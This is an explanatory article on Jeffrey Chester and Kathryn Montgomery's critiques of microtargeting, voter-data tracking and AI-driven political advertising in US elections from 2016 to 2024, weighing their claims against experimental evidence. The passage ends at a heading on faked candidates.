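# Jeffrey Chester on AI, microtargeting and political advertising in US elections

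## Chester, the Center for Digital Democracy and the 2016 election

Jeffrey Chester is an American media-policy advocate who has argued since 2017 that US election campaigns have adopted the data and targeting systems of commercial advertising. He runs the Center for Digital Democracy (CDD), a Washington non-profit that campaigns for online privacy. A former investigative reporter, film-maker and psychotherapist, he founded the Center for Media Education in the early 1990s with Kathryn C. Montgomery, a media scholar and his co-author on most of the work discussed below. The center led the campaign for the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, the first federal law protecting children's online privacy. Chester founded CDD as its successor in 2001, though CDD's *Our Staff* page presents the two as one organisation dating from 1991. His book *Digital Destiny: New Media and the Future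 of Democracy* came out in 2007.

Chester already knew the tracking technology when he turned to elections, because he had worked on children's privacy. In December 2012, after CDD had pressed for two and a half years, the Federal Trade Commission decided that cookies (small files that a website leaves in a browser to recognise it again), location data and other "persistent identifiers" count as personal information on services for children. Companies use the same identifiers to follow adults, and the United States has no general privacy law to stop them.

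Chester's central claim in his January 2017 essay *Our Next President* was that commercial surveillance, the continuous collection and use of people's data for marketing, had until recently served mainly to sell "junk food, credit cards and retail products", but that the Trump, Clinton and Sanders campaigns all used it on voters in 2016. Brad Parscale, Trump's digital director, had told reporters much the same thing before the election, saying that campaigns used what commercial marketers used, which in politics "just has fancier names".

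Microtargeting, choosing which voters see which message by using personal data about them, predates the 2016 election. Chester and Montgomery (2018), in *The Influence Industry*, a report for the non-profit Tactical Tech, describe how Barack Obama's 2008 campaign joined voter records to magazine subscriptions, credit histories and retail purchases. By 2016, more campaigns could buy such tools, and they spent more on them. Spending on digital political advertising rose from $159 million in 2012 to $1.4 billion in 2016, according to figures Chester and Montgomery took from the trade reporter Kate Kaye. This ninefold rise shows that campaigns believed in the tools, but not whether the tools worked, which is harder to establish.

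### One voter, seven techniques

In *The role of digital marketing in political campaigns*, Chester and Montgomery (2017) identified seven techniques that had moved from commerce into politics. A hypothetical voter, Denise, 44, of Erie, Pennsylvania, illustrates how they work together.

Denise first appears in a voter file, a list of registered voters built from public records. It gives her address and party registration, and shows that she voted in 2008 and 2012 but not 2014. It does not show how she voted. A campaign buys the file from a firm such as L2, which in 2016 also sold modelled scores on gun laws, gay marriage and school choice. These scores are predictions, so Denise can have one for school choice even though she has told nobody what she thinks about it.

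Next, a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data from many sources, uses software to find a record with the same name and address. The software adds details from that record, including income, children in the home, purchases and television habits. A matching firm then links Denise's postal and email addresses to cookies, internet addresses and the advertising number on her phone, a step the trade calls "onboarding". Linking a person's devices, accounts and offline records into one profile is called identity resolution. It allows the first of the seven techniques, *cross-device targeting*, in which the campaign can show Denise one ad on her laptop at work and its sequel on her phone that evening.

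The campaign also uploads its list to Facebook. Facebook compares the list with its accounts by name, age, gender, ZIP code, email, phone number and advertising ID, and groups the matching accounts into a custom audience. The campaign pays to reach Denise on Facebook without needing to see what she does there.

It can then ask for more people like her through *lookalike modelling*, which finds new targets whose data resemble those of known supporters or of any other group the advertiser supplies. Marcus, who is on no campaign's list, now gets the ad too. Chester and Montgomery object to this technique in particular because it works without "directly observing behaviour or obtaining consent".

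Three further techniques concern how the ad is delivered. *Programmatic advertising* is the automated buying and placing of ads. When Denise opens a news site, the ad space on her screen may be auctioned while the page loads, with the campaign's software bidding in milliseconds. *Geolocation targeting* uses the GPS, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals from her phone. A campaign can draw a "geofence", a virtual boundary around a rally or a district, and send ads to the phones that cross it. *Addressable television* lets a cable company send different ads to different set-top boxes. NCC Media, a sales platform owned by Comcast, Cox and Spectrum, combined viewing records from those boxes with voter data and data from the broker Experian.

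The last two techniques have more to do with the message. Advertisers value *online video* because it conveys emotion, and Google told campaigns that voters now decide in "micromoments" on their phones. *Psychographic targeting* fits messages to inferred personality, attitudes or emotions. A campaign might show Denise an ad with a burglar if it infers that she is anxious, or one with a flag if it infers that she is cheerful. Other software can vary and test the ad as it runs, a method that had become more important by 2020.

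Any of these steps can fail. Denise may have moved, she may share an email address with her ex-husband, or her personality score may be wrong. Chester and Montgomery write that onboarding ties a record to "what is believed to be" the person's online identity.

### What the vendors said

During the 2016 campaign, the authors monitored ads and collected examples, read trade journals and company documents, attended conferences on digital politics, and analysed the main providers' sales materials and case studies. This was a sensible way to study a largely hidden business when platforms kept no public archive of political ads. Few academics were reading this material so closely.

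Most of the claims about what these tools can do come from the companies that sell them. The description of "Voter-Centric Cross Device Storytelling", a Drawbridge product, in the 2017 paper comes from Drawbridge. Stirista itself said that it had matched 155 million voters to email addresses, cookies and social-media accounts, and Experian itself claimed insight into the voter's "heart and mind". Facebook's case study, which credits its ads with shifting voters towards Senator Pat Toomey of Pennsylvania, is also marketing to other candidates.

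Chester and Montgomery usually mark marketing claims with "claims" or "is said to", but they tend to drop these markers in their discussion sections. They present one such claim as a finding near the end of the 2018 report, where they write that campaigns "can now identify, find, track, and target these individuals wherever they go".

The research is much firmer on uptake. It shows that the products existed, that both parties bought them, and that Google and Facebook assigned staff to help. Some of the evidence comes from outside sales material, including an internal Facebook paper that Bloomberg obtained in 2018. According to the paper, Trump's campaign had 5.9 million versions of ads to Clinton's 66,000 and made better use of the platform. But his team was testing those versions mainly to find new donors, which is very different from changing anyone's vote.

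How much Trump spent on Facebook is uncertain. In *Enough Already!*, a CDD guide for voters, Chester and Rosenfeld (2018) put his spending there from June to November 2016 at $44 million. *The Influence Industry*, published within weeks of the guide, gives $150 million for his advertising on Facebook and Instagram overall. The periods may differ, but neither text explains the gap.

### Cambridge Analytica

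Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that worked for Trump and had a British parent, SCL Group, made the most widely circulated claims of any vendor. It said it could determine "the personality of every single adult in the United States of America". Its model scored people on openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, a standard set of traits known as OCEAN. Staff then wrote messages for each type. For an audience high in both neuroticism and conscientiousness, the chief executive, Alexander Nix, made the broad recommendation of a message that "is rational and fear based or emotionally based".

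Chester's January 2017 essay repeated the firm's account at length, including its claims to have 5,000 data points on each of 220 million Americans and 1.5 billion views of its ads. By December, he and Montgomery were more careful. They noted that the firm had made conflicting claims and that critics doubted its impact, citing a sceptical *New York Times* report with "many scoff" in its headline and an essay by the political-communication scholar David Karpf. They also cited, in the firm's favour, a Gold award it received in 2017 from the Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body. An advertising prize for the firm's case study is weak evidence, and in March 2018 the trade press reported that the foundation would review the award. The matching passage in the 2018 report still mentions "scrutiny and debate" over the firm's techniques but omits the sentence about doubts over its impact.

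In October 2020 the UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, closed an investigation she had opened in 2017, and her findings largely supported the sceptics. She concluded that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology, and that its claim to have 5,000 data points per person looked exaggerated. Some of its own staff had doubted how reliable the modelling was.

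This weakens the January 2017 essay, which described a company that could find and stir disaffected rural voters, but it supports the 2018 report. In March 2018, *The Observer* and *The New York Times* revealed that Cambridge Analytica held data harvested from more than 50 million Facebook profiles, a figure Facebook later raised to 87 million. Facebook blamed a rogue developer, saying that a Cambridge University researcher's app had extracted the data and broken the company's terms. Chester and Montgomery replied that the affair was "in many ways, the logical outcome" of the data-driven marketing business, and that calling it an aberration hid the nature of Facebook's business model. Their argument is stronger if the firm's methods were ordinary, as Denham found.

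They had other grounds for it. IBM was selling personality portraits based on the same five traits. A political action committee backing Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who ran against Trump for the nomination, had used Facebook's own sorting of its users by ideology. Trump's team accepted Facebook's offer of staff to work in its digital office, and Clinton's declined. A campaign could also pay to reach a particular kind of Facebook user, and they wrote that "no release of data is necessary" to do so.

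That last point is their strongest, but it also complicates their argument. Facebook makes its money by keeping users' data and charging advertisers for access to those users. An app that takes data from tens of millions of profiles undermines that business, so the leak owed more to Facebook's loose control of outside developers than to its advertising. "Logical outcome" therefore claims too much about the leak, but it holds up as an account of voter targeting, because Cambridge Analytica's clients could have bought most of what they wanted directly from Facebook.

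A careful voter can do only so much if the problem is an ordinary business, and *Enough Already!* more or less concedes this. Chester and the journalist Steven Rosenfeld wrote the guide for the 2018 midterms. They tell readers to turn off interest-based ads, clear their cookies, reset the advertising ID on their phones and distrust whatever still reaches them. But they also quote Danny O'Brien of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, who points out that much targeting rests on what companies know about "people like you". Marcus could follow most of the advice and still get the ad. The guide is also the least cautious of these publications, stating that online campaigns in 2016 had "a profound impact" and offering counts of shares and retweets as the evidence.

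### The "voter suppression" ads

The most serious charge against the Trump campaign is that it used these tools to discourage people from voting, and it comes from the campaign itself. On 27 October 2016, Joshua Green and Sasha Issenberg published an account in *Bloomberg Businessweek* of the campaign's digital office in San Antonio. An unnamed senior official told them, "We have three major voter suppression operations under way." The operations targeted idealistic white liberals, young women and African Americans, three groups that Clinton needed to win by wide margins.

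The passage, which The Week's *Trump senior official says campaign is actively trying to 'suppress' voters* reprinted, describes three rather different efforts as voter suppression. To put off liberals who had preferred Bernie Sanders, Trump brought up Clinton's leaked emails and her support for a Pacific trade deal during a televised debate. To put off young women, the campaign put forward women who accused Bill Clinton of sexual assault. Neither effort needed a database, and only the third ran out of public view. It reminded infrequent Black voters, particularly in Florida, that Hillary Clinton had spoken of "super predators" in 1996. Morris (2016), in *Trump's Digital Team Orchestrating "Three Major Voter Suppression Operations"*, adds that the campaign sent residents of Miami's Little Haiti criticism of the Clinton Foundation's work in Haiti. He also notes that the tactics might be less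 effective than the official boasted.

Chester and Montgomery present all three as a Facebook operation that used custom audiences and "dark posts", paid posts visible only to the users an advertiser selects. That description fits the third effort much better than the other two. They usefully point out that in direct marketing, "suppression" means leaving people off a mailing list, for instance because they have already bought the product. A marketer might use the word innocently, but the official went on to predict that the tactics would hurt Clinton's ability to turn these voters out. Still, reminding voters of something a candidate really said is a familiar and lawful kind of negative campaigning. It differs from giving out a false polling date, although the term "suppression" covers both.

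Stronger evidence of intent appeared four years later, when Rabkin, Basnett and colleagues (2020) obtained the database behind the campaign for *Revealed*, an investigation by Britain's Channel 4 News. The database held records on almost 200 million Americans. In 16 battleground states, an algorithm had sorted voters into eight groups, one of them named "Deterrence". Trump's chief data scientist later publicly described its members as people the campaign "hope don't show up to vote". The group included 3.5 million Black Americans. Black people made up 32% of the population and 61% of the group in Georgia, 22% and 46% in North Carolina, and 5.4% and 17% in Wisconsin. A model built to identify likely Clinton voters would select Black voters disproportionately even if race were not among its inputs, so these shares alone do not show whether the campaign sorted by race.

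What happened to the people on the list is much less clear. Parscale had said he was "nearly 100 percent sure" that no campaign of his targeted African Americans. Rabkin and colleagues found a confidential Cambridge Analytica document that contradicts him. It records $55,000 spent in Georgia alone on showing the "Predators video" to an audience marked "AA". The Washington Post's *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016* reported that the president's re-election campaign called the story "fake news", and that an aide who had handled data in 2016 said the material went unused. Nobody outside Facebook and the campaign could check which ads reached the group. Black turnout fell in 2016 for the first time in 20 years, but that was also the first presidential election since 2004 without Obama on the ballot. The list shows whom the campaign hoped would stay at home, but it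 cannot show that anyone did so because of an ad.

The closest thing to a test of the effect on turnout came this year. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, had about 13,500 volunteers install software that recorded the Facebook ads they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election, then had the volunteers matched to official turnout records. The researchers identified 59,771 suppression ads: calls to boycott the election, false voting information, promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on a candidate that appeared to come from her own side. All came from sponsors, including the Russian Internet Research Agency, that filed no reports with the federal election or tax authorities, so these were not the Trump campaign's declared ads.

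The ads were not assigned at random, so Kim and colleagues reweighted the people who saw none to resemble those who saw them on 35 characteristics, including past voting. After reweighting, turnout was 65.89% among people who saw the ads and 67.75% among those who did not, a gap of 1.86 percentage points. The estimated gap was about 17 points among non-white voters in battleground counties where minorities form the majority.

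These results deserve respect because the study used recorded ad exposure and real voting records, while earlier work relied on proxies and surveys. But they are also fragile. The authors call the average effect small and warn that observational data limit any causal conclusion. The difference in turnout was not statistically significant between people exposed to the ads and those who had seen other political ads or none. Some of the subgroup estimates are also imprecise. The figure of 4.7 million lost votes comes from applying the turnout gap to all of the roughly 250 million Americans of voting age, as though all of them had seen the ads.

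There is reason to be wary of claims of large effects in this field. Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026) argue in *Big if true* that the picture of voters as easily swayed by minor stimuli is fragile. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), including Kim herself, detected no effect on turnout when they removed political ads from users' feeds in 2020. Kim and colleagues answer that such an average could still hide harm to a small group that an advertiser had singled out. The evidence on the Trump campaign's own dark posts is even weaker, because Facebook's searchable archive of political ads goes back only to May 2018, and neither the company nor the campaign had released the 2016 audience lists when Channel 4 broadcast its findings.

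## The 2020 election: machine learning and the charge of manipulation

Chester and Montgomery (2019) wrote *The digital commercialisation of US politics* as an "early warning system", ten months before the 2020 presidential election. Much of their evidence again came from the industry and its trade press. Their strongest accusation was that some of the new techniques are "inherently manipulative", whoever uses them.

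They identified five trends in commercial marketing that campaigns could use in 2020. Mergers had put data and advertising software under the same owners. Interpublic, a group of ad agencies, bought the data broker Acxiom in 2018, and its rival Publicis bought another broker, Epsilon, a year later. Identity resolution had become more precise because companies now used machine learning, software that finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases. Location data had also become a political product. Before the 2018 midterms, a trade group used voter-file and Google data to identify likely voters and sent them banner ads in the navigation app Waze, linked to a video that played only when the car was stopped. The remaining trends were the spread of political ads to streaming television, which mattered more in 2024, and the automated personalisation of ads.

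The paper often mentions artificial intelligence, which campaigns in 2019 used mostly to predict voters' views and select whom to target, and seldom to produce text or images. To produce a voter score, a firm typically surveys a few thousand people, uses software to find which details in their records are associated with which answers, and applies the pattern to everyone else in the voter file. The data firm Resonate said that it had analysed more than 15 billion page loads a day during a Senate race in Alabama and identified over 240,000 "persuadable" voters. WPA Intelligence won an industry award for a system that it said produced up to 900 million voter scores a night in the last two months of the 2018 campaign.

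Both figures count the software's output. Since 900 million is several times the number of American voters, many people must have had several scores each, and the total does not measure how often the scores were right. Chester and Montgomery do not report a test of whether the 240,000 were in fact "persuadable", which would require showing ads to some of them, withholding the ads from the rest and comparing the two groups.

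### One ad, 6,250 versions

Their argument about manipulation depends mainly on dynamic creative optimisation, in which software assembles many versions of an ad, tests them and shows more of those that perform best. Suppose a campaign wants donations from people like Denise, the hypothetical voter in Erie. Its staff upload photographs, headlines, lines of text and buttons reading "Donate" or "Learn more", and set a goal, such as clicks or completed donations. The software shows different combinations to different people, records who responds and drops the weak combinations. It can do this separately for each audience, so Denise gets a photograph of a classroom because women of her age have been clicking on it, while Marcus gets a flag. If she clicks but doesn't donate, the campaign can try another version on her phone that evening.

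Facebook's tool could turn one ad into up to 6,250 combinations, according to a trade report that Chester and Montgomery quote. An advertiser reaches that number by supplying ten images or videos and five each of titles, texts, descriptions and buttons.

Campaigns had long used a simpler method, the A/B test. Staff write two versions that differ in one respect, send each to a random half of a sample, count the responses and use the more successful version for everybody. Because the versions are assigned at random, staff can tell that the change caused the difference in responses. Dynamic optimisation is faster but gives up some of this knowledge. The software keeps changing who sees each version, so one may look strong because it went to keener people, and the campaign can use the winner without learning why it won.

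The figure of 6,250 is a maximum, and a campaign would struggle to test that many versions properly. If an ad reaches a million people, each version gets 160 viewers. If one viewer in a hundred clicks, each version collects one or two clicks, too few to tell whether it works better than the others or got its clicks by chance. The software therefore has to pool its results, for instance by comparing photographs across hundreds of combinations. It has to pool different people's responses for the same reason. Chester and Montgomery write that these systems assess "how each individual responds", but Denise supplies a handful of clicks at most, so the software chooses her version largely by guessing from the responses of people who resemble her.

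### The manipulation argument

Chester and Montgomery make the charge in one dense paragraph, which comes down to four claims:

1. Campaigns hold intimate data on voters, including patterns of behaviour, psychographic profiles and viewing histories.
2. They use the data to test messages on individuals and change the messages according to the response.
3. The messages work by appealing to non-rational biases.
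4. Voters whom campaigns steer in this way lose the independent judgement that democracy needs.

They describe the data and the testing themselves. For the claims about biases and judgement they rely on other scholars.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. People usually know when they are being persuaded with reasons or coerced by the removal of alternatives. The victim of manipulation does not know, and may act for reasons that are not really their own. The harm lies in the process of deciding, so it occurs even when the person ends up better off.

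*Voter preferences, voter manipulation, voter analytics* (Burkell and Regan, 2019) starts from the psychological finding that people often construct their preferences while making a decision, which gives power to whoever arranges the information in front of them. In one experiment it describes, researchers blended photographs of candidates with a little of the viewer's own face. Viewers supported these candidates more than did people who saw them blended with someone else's face, even though they had not noticed the alteration and it gave them no reason to prefer the candidates.

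But no campaign ran that experiment. Burkell and Regan cite Chester and Montgomery's 2018 report, including its account of Cambridge Analytica, as evidence that real campaigns exploited voters' psychological weaknesses in 2016. Cambridge Analytica's claims have held up badly. Chester and Montgomery in turn cite Burkell and Regan for the view that such techniques are manipulative, in a paper published on the same day and in the same special issue of a journal as Burkell and Regan's. Together, the two papers make a good case that campaigns could exploit biases but a weak case that they do.

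Neither of the supporting papers condemns all tailored persuasion. Susser and colleagues accept that a doctor who advertises contact details on a health website is informing people, but say that a psychiatrist who advertises to people whom a system has flagged as probably depressed, at the hours when they feel worst, is exploiting them. By that test, a campaign that tells Denise where its candidate stands on school choice, because it thinks she cares about schools, is doing ordinary politics. The ad with the burglar is much more likely to count as manipulation if she gets it because a model rates her as anxious and she has no way of finding that out. Burkell and Regan focus their argument on psychographic profiling, though they admit that it is hard to separate from earlier profiling.

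"Inherently" is therefore too strong a word for dynamic optimisation. The software favours whichever version of an ad gets the most responses, whether because it gives the polling station's opening hours or because its picture frightens people. If frightening ads get more clicks, the software will show more of them, without anyone at the campaign having decided to frighten voters. This is arguably the most worrying feature of these systems, yet Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, so it may fall outside a definition that Chester and Montgomery rely on.

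Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, question the step from manipulation to lost judgement. They imagine a woman whose app keeps prompting her to examine her goals and drop any that she holds only out of convention. She comes to endorse everything she does, yet the app seems to have an illegitimate hold over her. They argue that if an app can manipulate someone who remains autonomous, a researcher who finds manipulation still has to show that people have lost their autonomy. This demand for evidence is fair, although the example is debatable because the app works more or less in the open and so might not count as manipulation on Susser's definition.

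Some of that evidence suggests that the influence does not depend entirely on being hidden. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) used pop-ups to warn people that a political ad might be tailored to their personality, but the tailored ads kept a persuasive advantage. Susser and colleagues had already written that merely telling people they are targets does not neutralise the effect.

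Chester and Montgomery also concede that the tools do some good. Newcomers on small budgets, such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in 2018, used social media and mobile video to reach voters whom other candidates had overlooked, and real-time targeting could make turnout drives more efficient than knocking on doors. These benefits are hard to reconcile with a charge against the technique itself, since a campaign can optimise a reminder to vote in the same way as an attack on an opponent. Susser and colleagues would accept that the charge applies to both, because they hold that manipulating people for their own good still does some harm, though a greater benefit may justify it. Chester and Montgomery want the rules to distinguish turnout work from efforts to discourage voting, which implies that the wrong lies in the campaign's purpose.

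### Did the ads move anyone?

In 2017, the communication scholar Jessica Baldwin-Philippi questioned how effective data-driven tools are in politics and how widely campaigns would adopt them. Chester and Montgomery acknowledge her doubts and grant that it may be too early to say. But they argue that digital marketing has succeeded in selling products around the world, that the industry has developed ways to measure its impact, and that continued investment makes digital marketing likely to play an important role in politics.

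The commercial half of this reply has better support than the trade-body documents they cite. Kim and colleagues, in their study of suppression ads, point to randomised marketing trials in which microtargeting produced 150 to 183% more profit than conventional advertising. But these gains are relative. If an ordinary ad persuades one person in a thousand, an ad that does two and a half times as well persuades only two or three. That increase can be very profitable for a company. Voters also have firmer loyalties than shoppers, and in a presidential race they hear from the other side every day.

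Experiments from the 2020 election provide more direct evidence. Allcott and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to study 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For the six weeks before the vote, they removed all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users on each platform. For another group on Facebook, they removed only ads targeted using the advertiser's own data: custom audiences, visitors to the campaign's website and lookalike audiences. This came close to removing the kind of targeting that Chester and Montgomery describe. Presidential ads in that group fell from 4.7 a week to 0.55.

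As with turnout, removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election or opinions of Trump. The effects did not differ significantly for undecided voters or for Black and Hispanic users. The number and type of ads people saw help to explain this. The average Facebook user who kept the ads saw 132 in six weeks, counting repeats, and the presidential ads came mainly from the party the user already supported. About 46% of presidential ads were for fundraising and 26% were for persuasion. Undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds, which suggests that campaigns did not focus their spending on exploiting undecided voters' doubts.

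The result on turnout is less conclusive than it first appears. Participants' own reports of voting rule out effects larger than about 0.7 percentage points. Official records for Facebook users who supported or leaned towards a party are consistent with a wider range of effects, from ads lowering turnout by about 3 points to raising it by about 1. That range includes the 1.86-point gap that Kim and colleagues found for suppression ads. The study also covers only volunteers and only the end of a bitter, heavily reported race. It does not show that campaigns wasted their money, because Allcott and colleagues cannot rule out that $1,000 of ads gained as many as 30 net votes, compared with an earlier estimate of about six for television.

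Six weeks may be too late to change minds. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that ran for eight months. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million in five battleground states on ads against Trump and for Biden. It used modelled scores to choose voters who seemed persuadable and knew little about politics or rarely followed it, and it withheld the ads from a random group. The researchers then compared turnout records for 1,999,282 voters aged 18 to 55, about 288,000 of whom were in the group without ads. Voters whom the platforms matched to an account received an average of 754 ad impressions.

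The ads' estimated effect on overall turnout was a fall of 0.06 points, indistinguishable from zero. But turnout rose by 0.4 points among voters who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, a statistically significant difference. Only about 60% of the voters on the list could be matched, so the effect on people who saw the ads may have been somewhat larger. If the same effects held for all 3.3 million voters eligible for the ads, roughly 6,000 people across five states would have turned out or stayed at home because of them. Biden's margin in Arizona alone was about 10,500 votes. The study could not measure whether anyone switched candidates.

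This is experimental evidence that attacks on a candidate can stop a few of that candidate's likely supporters from voting, as Trump's team had hoped in 2016. But the method is expensive, and Aggarwal and colleagues consider it implausible that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook ads changed turnout enough to affect the 2016 result.

Both experiments compared people who saw political ads with people who saw fewer or none, so they cannot show what tailoring adds. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues studied this directly in surveys about policy ads in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023). They tested messages in advance, used machine learning to predict which would work best on whom, and compared the results with simpler strategies, such as showing everyone the message that had done best overall. In the first of two studies, tailoring increased the persuasive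 effect by at least about 70%. Kim and colleagues cite a gain of this size as a sign that targeted campaigns have a substantial impact.

David Rand, a co-author of the study, drew nearly the opposite lesson, telling MIT Sloan, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works." He meant targeting on several attributes at once, which did no better than targeting on one. The 70% gain also came mostly from one of the two policies, and the advantage shrank in the second study. Burkell and Regan had answered sceptics by saying that older research looked at conventional ads and might underestimate the effect of finer profiling. Tappin and colleagues did test finer profiling, though only in a survey, and found no benefit from the extra detail. Matching the message to the audience helps, but knowing one fact about a voter, such as their ideology, may be enough.

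### What survives if the effects are small

These findings most weaken the claim about independent judgement. An ad that does not sway Denise may still be a wrongful attempt to manipulate her, but it has not taken away her judgement. To defend the claim, Chester and Montgomery would need to identify voters on whom the ads work far better than average. Kim and colleagues may have found such a group for suppression ads in 2016, though their evidence is observational. None of these experiments isolates dynamic creative optimisation, so its effect on votes remains largely unknown.

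The privacy complaint doesn't depend on whether the ads work, because a campaign that buys Denise's purchases, movements and viewing history has them either way. The experiments arguably strengthen this complaint. If targeting by one attribute persuades as well as targeting by several, campaigns are collecting a great deal of intimate information for very little benefit, and it is harder to defend the intrusion as necessary for relevant political messages.

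Concerns about equal treatment also remain, although the evidence points to a less visible problem than manipulation. Independents saw the fewest political ads of any group on Facebook in 2020. Because of targeting, they missed much of what campaigns were telling their own supporters.

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments that US campaigns ran on the testing platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. Some ads persuaded better than others by small but meaningful amounts, and common theories of persuasion were poor at predicting which. Campaigns therefore have good reason to test ads, but Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the gains go mainly to those with enough money to show the winning ads on a large scale. This weakens the hope that cheap digital tools will favour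 newcomers. It also gives Chester and Montgomery an objection on grounds of fairness, even if the ads deceive no one.

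## The 2024 election: streaming television and generative AI

Chester and Montgomery's *How TV Watches Us* (2024) came out on 7 October, four weeks before the presidential election. The report describes how streaming companies track their viewers, mostly to sell them groceries, medicines and toys. Only about a page deals with campaigns. In it, Chester and Montgomery repeat their argument that politicians are adopting marketers' tools, and extend it to the television set, which few people think of as a tracking device.

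### How a television identifies a household

Connected TV (CTV) is television delivered over the internet, either to a smart TV or through a device such as a Roku. Streaming made up 40.3% of American television use in June 2024, the largest share the ratings company Nielsen had reported for any type of television. Some services charge a subscription, while others, such as Fox's Tubi, are free and earn money from ads. Like the addressable cable boxes of 2016, streaming services can show different ads to neighbours who are watching the same programme.

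Someone setting up a smart TV may agree to a series of terms, one of which turns on automatic content recognition (ACR). This software captures each frame on the screen and converts it into a code, or "fingerprint". It sends the codes to a database of known programmes and ads, where a match identifies what the TV is showing. Because ACR works from the picture, it can also recognise cable channels and video games, both of which Samsung lists among its sources.

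The manufacturer now has a viewing history for a device, which a campaign needs to connect to voters. An identity graph, the database that identity resolution produces, helps make this connection by adding the television's ID to the phones, email addresses and accounts already linked to the home. TransUnion, a credit bureau and data broker, uses AI to group identifiers into people and households and to score the strength of each link. Once a graph ties Denise's set to her address, a campaign can match the set to the voter file and request, for instance, households that watch a lot of television news and include someone who skipped the 2014 election.

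Sellers then offer much of this ad space through the same kind of programmatic auction used on websites. If the campaign wins the slot on Denise's screen, she sees its ad while Marcus, watching the same programme, sees one for a truck. Vizio, another manufacturer, offers to show a related ad afterwards on the household's phones and computers. A tracking pixel in an ad can record that the ad played, so the seller can later check whether the household visited a website or bought something.

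These figures again come from the vendors. Disney claims to have profiles on 110 million households, and NBCUniversal claims data on more than 200 million adults. Samba TV, whose software runs on sets from two dozen brands, says it can tell with 90% accuracy which devices belong to a person. Targeting is also harder on televisions than on phones because people are more likely to share them. If Denise's teenage son is watching alone, the campaign has paid to reach someone who can't vote. Chester and Montgomery write that LG's data allow targeting "at the individual viewer level", which they infer from the categories of data LG offers and the identity tools available elsewhere. LG says the data are anonymous. The inference is reasonable, but campaigns can probably target households more reliably than individuals.

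Rob Enderle, a technology analyst, made a broader objection in E-Commerce Times' *Streaming TV Industry Snooping on Viewers at Grand Scale*. He said that the report pointed to possible problems without hard evidence of wrongdoing, and that most users accept tracking in return for better programmes and ads. Greg Sterling, another analyst, said that users hardly know about the tracking, since the ways to opt out are buried in terms and conditions. The article also reports that only 29% of people who watch streaming services with ads think the ads are relevant to them. Viewers therefore get little benefit from giving up so much data, but the figure also suggests that the targeting is much cruder than the vendors claim.

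### What campaigns could buy

Experian called CTV the fastest-growing medium for political ads, and Chester and Montgomery cite a forecast of more than $1.5 billion in spending on it in 2024. According to AAPC's *October 17, 2024 Advocacy News* (2024), a newsletter from the political consultants' trade body, observers expected spending on all political ads to pass $10 billion. On those figures, CTV's share would have been around 15%.

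Experian offered campaigns more than 240 "politically relevant" audiences. The Trade Desk, whose software buys ad space for advertisers, worked with the measurement company Comscore to target viewers by the television news and other programmes they watched. It promised "near one to one" messages to "identified supporters". Campaigns also used automatic content recognition (ACR) data to find out what their target households were watching.

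The promise about identified supporters fits what Allcott and colleagues found on Facebook in 2020, where presidential ads went mainly to people who already supported the party. A campaign can use such precise targeting to raise money or turn out its own voters without persuading anyone to switch sides.

Chester and Montgomery are concerned about what else the tools permit. In Center for Digital Democracy's *Streaming Television Industry Conducting Vast Surveillance of Viewers* (2024), the press release for the report, they warn that candidates could "run covert personalized campaigns" using voters' viewing habits, purchases and emotional states, and that this could spread disinformation and deepen polarisation. But they don't name any candidate who had done this or describe any political ad. Enderle's complaint about evidence is therefore stronger here than on privacy, where the harm Chester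 and Montgomery allege is the data collection itself.

Their argument about secrecy is better supported. By 2024, social-media companies had faced some public scrutiny over political advertising, but streaming companies had faced little. Outside trackers record political ads on CTV and estimate their cost, but knowing that an ad ran doesn't show which homes the campaign chose or left out. Facebook's dark posts raised much the same problem in 2016.

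### Thousands of versions of an ad

Political campaigns can use generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video, to make many versions of an ad for different viewers or to fake an opponent's words or image. Chester and Montgomery write about the tailored ads, although the fakes got most of the public attention.

The software they described in 2019 could assemble up to 6,250 versions of one ad, but people had to supply the pictures and the text. Generative AI can supply those too. Experian says that it can create thousands of variations of a television ad in seconds. The changes might include the actors' clothes, the voiceover, the address of the nearest shop or a discount code. NBCUniversal announced in 2024 that it would use generative AI to analyse its programmes and combine the results with its data on viewers. This would give advertisers 300 audience segments based on emotion.

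Software can also alter the programmes themselves. In *virtual product placement*, it finds a suitable surface in a finished scene, such as a table or a wall, and adds a branded object or a sign. The ad-technology firm TripleLift does this with Amazon's cloud service, and NBCUniversal's streaming channel Peacock has worked with TripleLift to add products after filming. Chester and Montgomery quote a marketing executive who describes one customer seeing a Coca-Cola on the table while another sees green tea in the same scene. Peacock's version is more limited, since adding an object after filming does not by itself give each viewer a different scene.

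These examples all come from commerce. A campaign could in principle put a yard sign in the background of Denise's favourite drama and leave it out of Marcus's, which would be a much clearer case of hidden influence than an ordinary ad adjusted by software. Chester and Montgomery do not report that anyone has tried it. Their argument that generative AI threatens elections through personalised television depends on the likelihood that campaigns will copy commercial advertisers, as they have before.

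Campaigns may well copy them, but even if ads are cheap to produce, testing so many versions is still hard, especially on television, where few people respond to an ad immediately. There is also little reason yet to think that a campaign needs thousands of versions, since Tappin and colleagues found no added benefit from matching a message to more than one fact about a voter.

### Faked candidates

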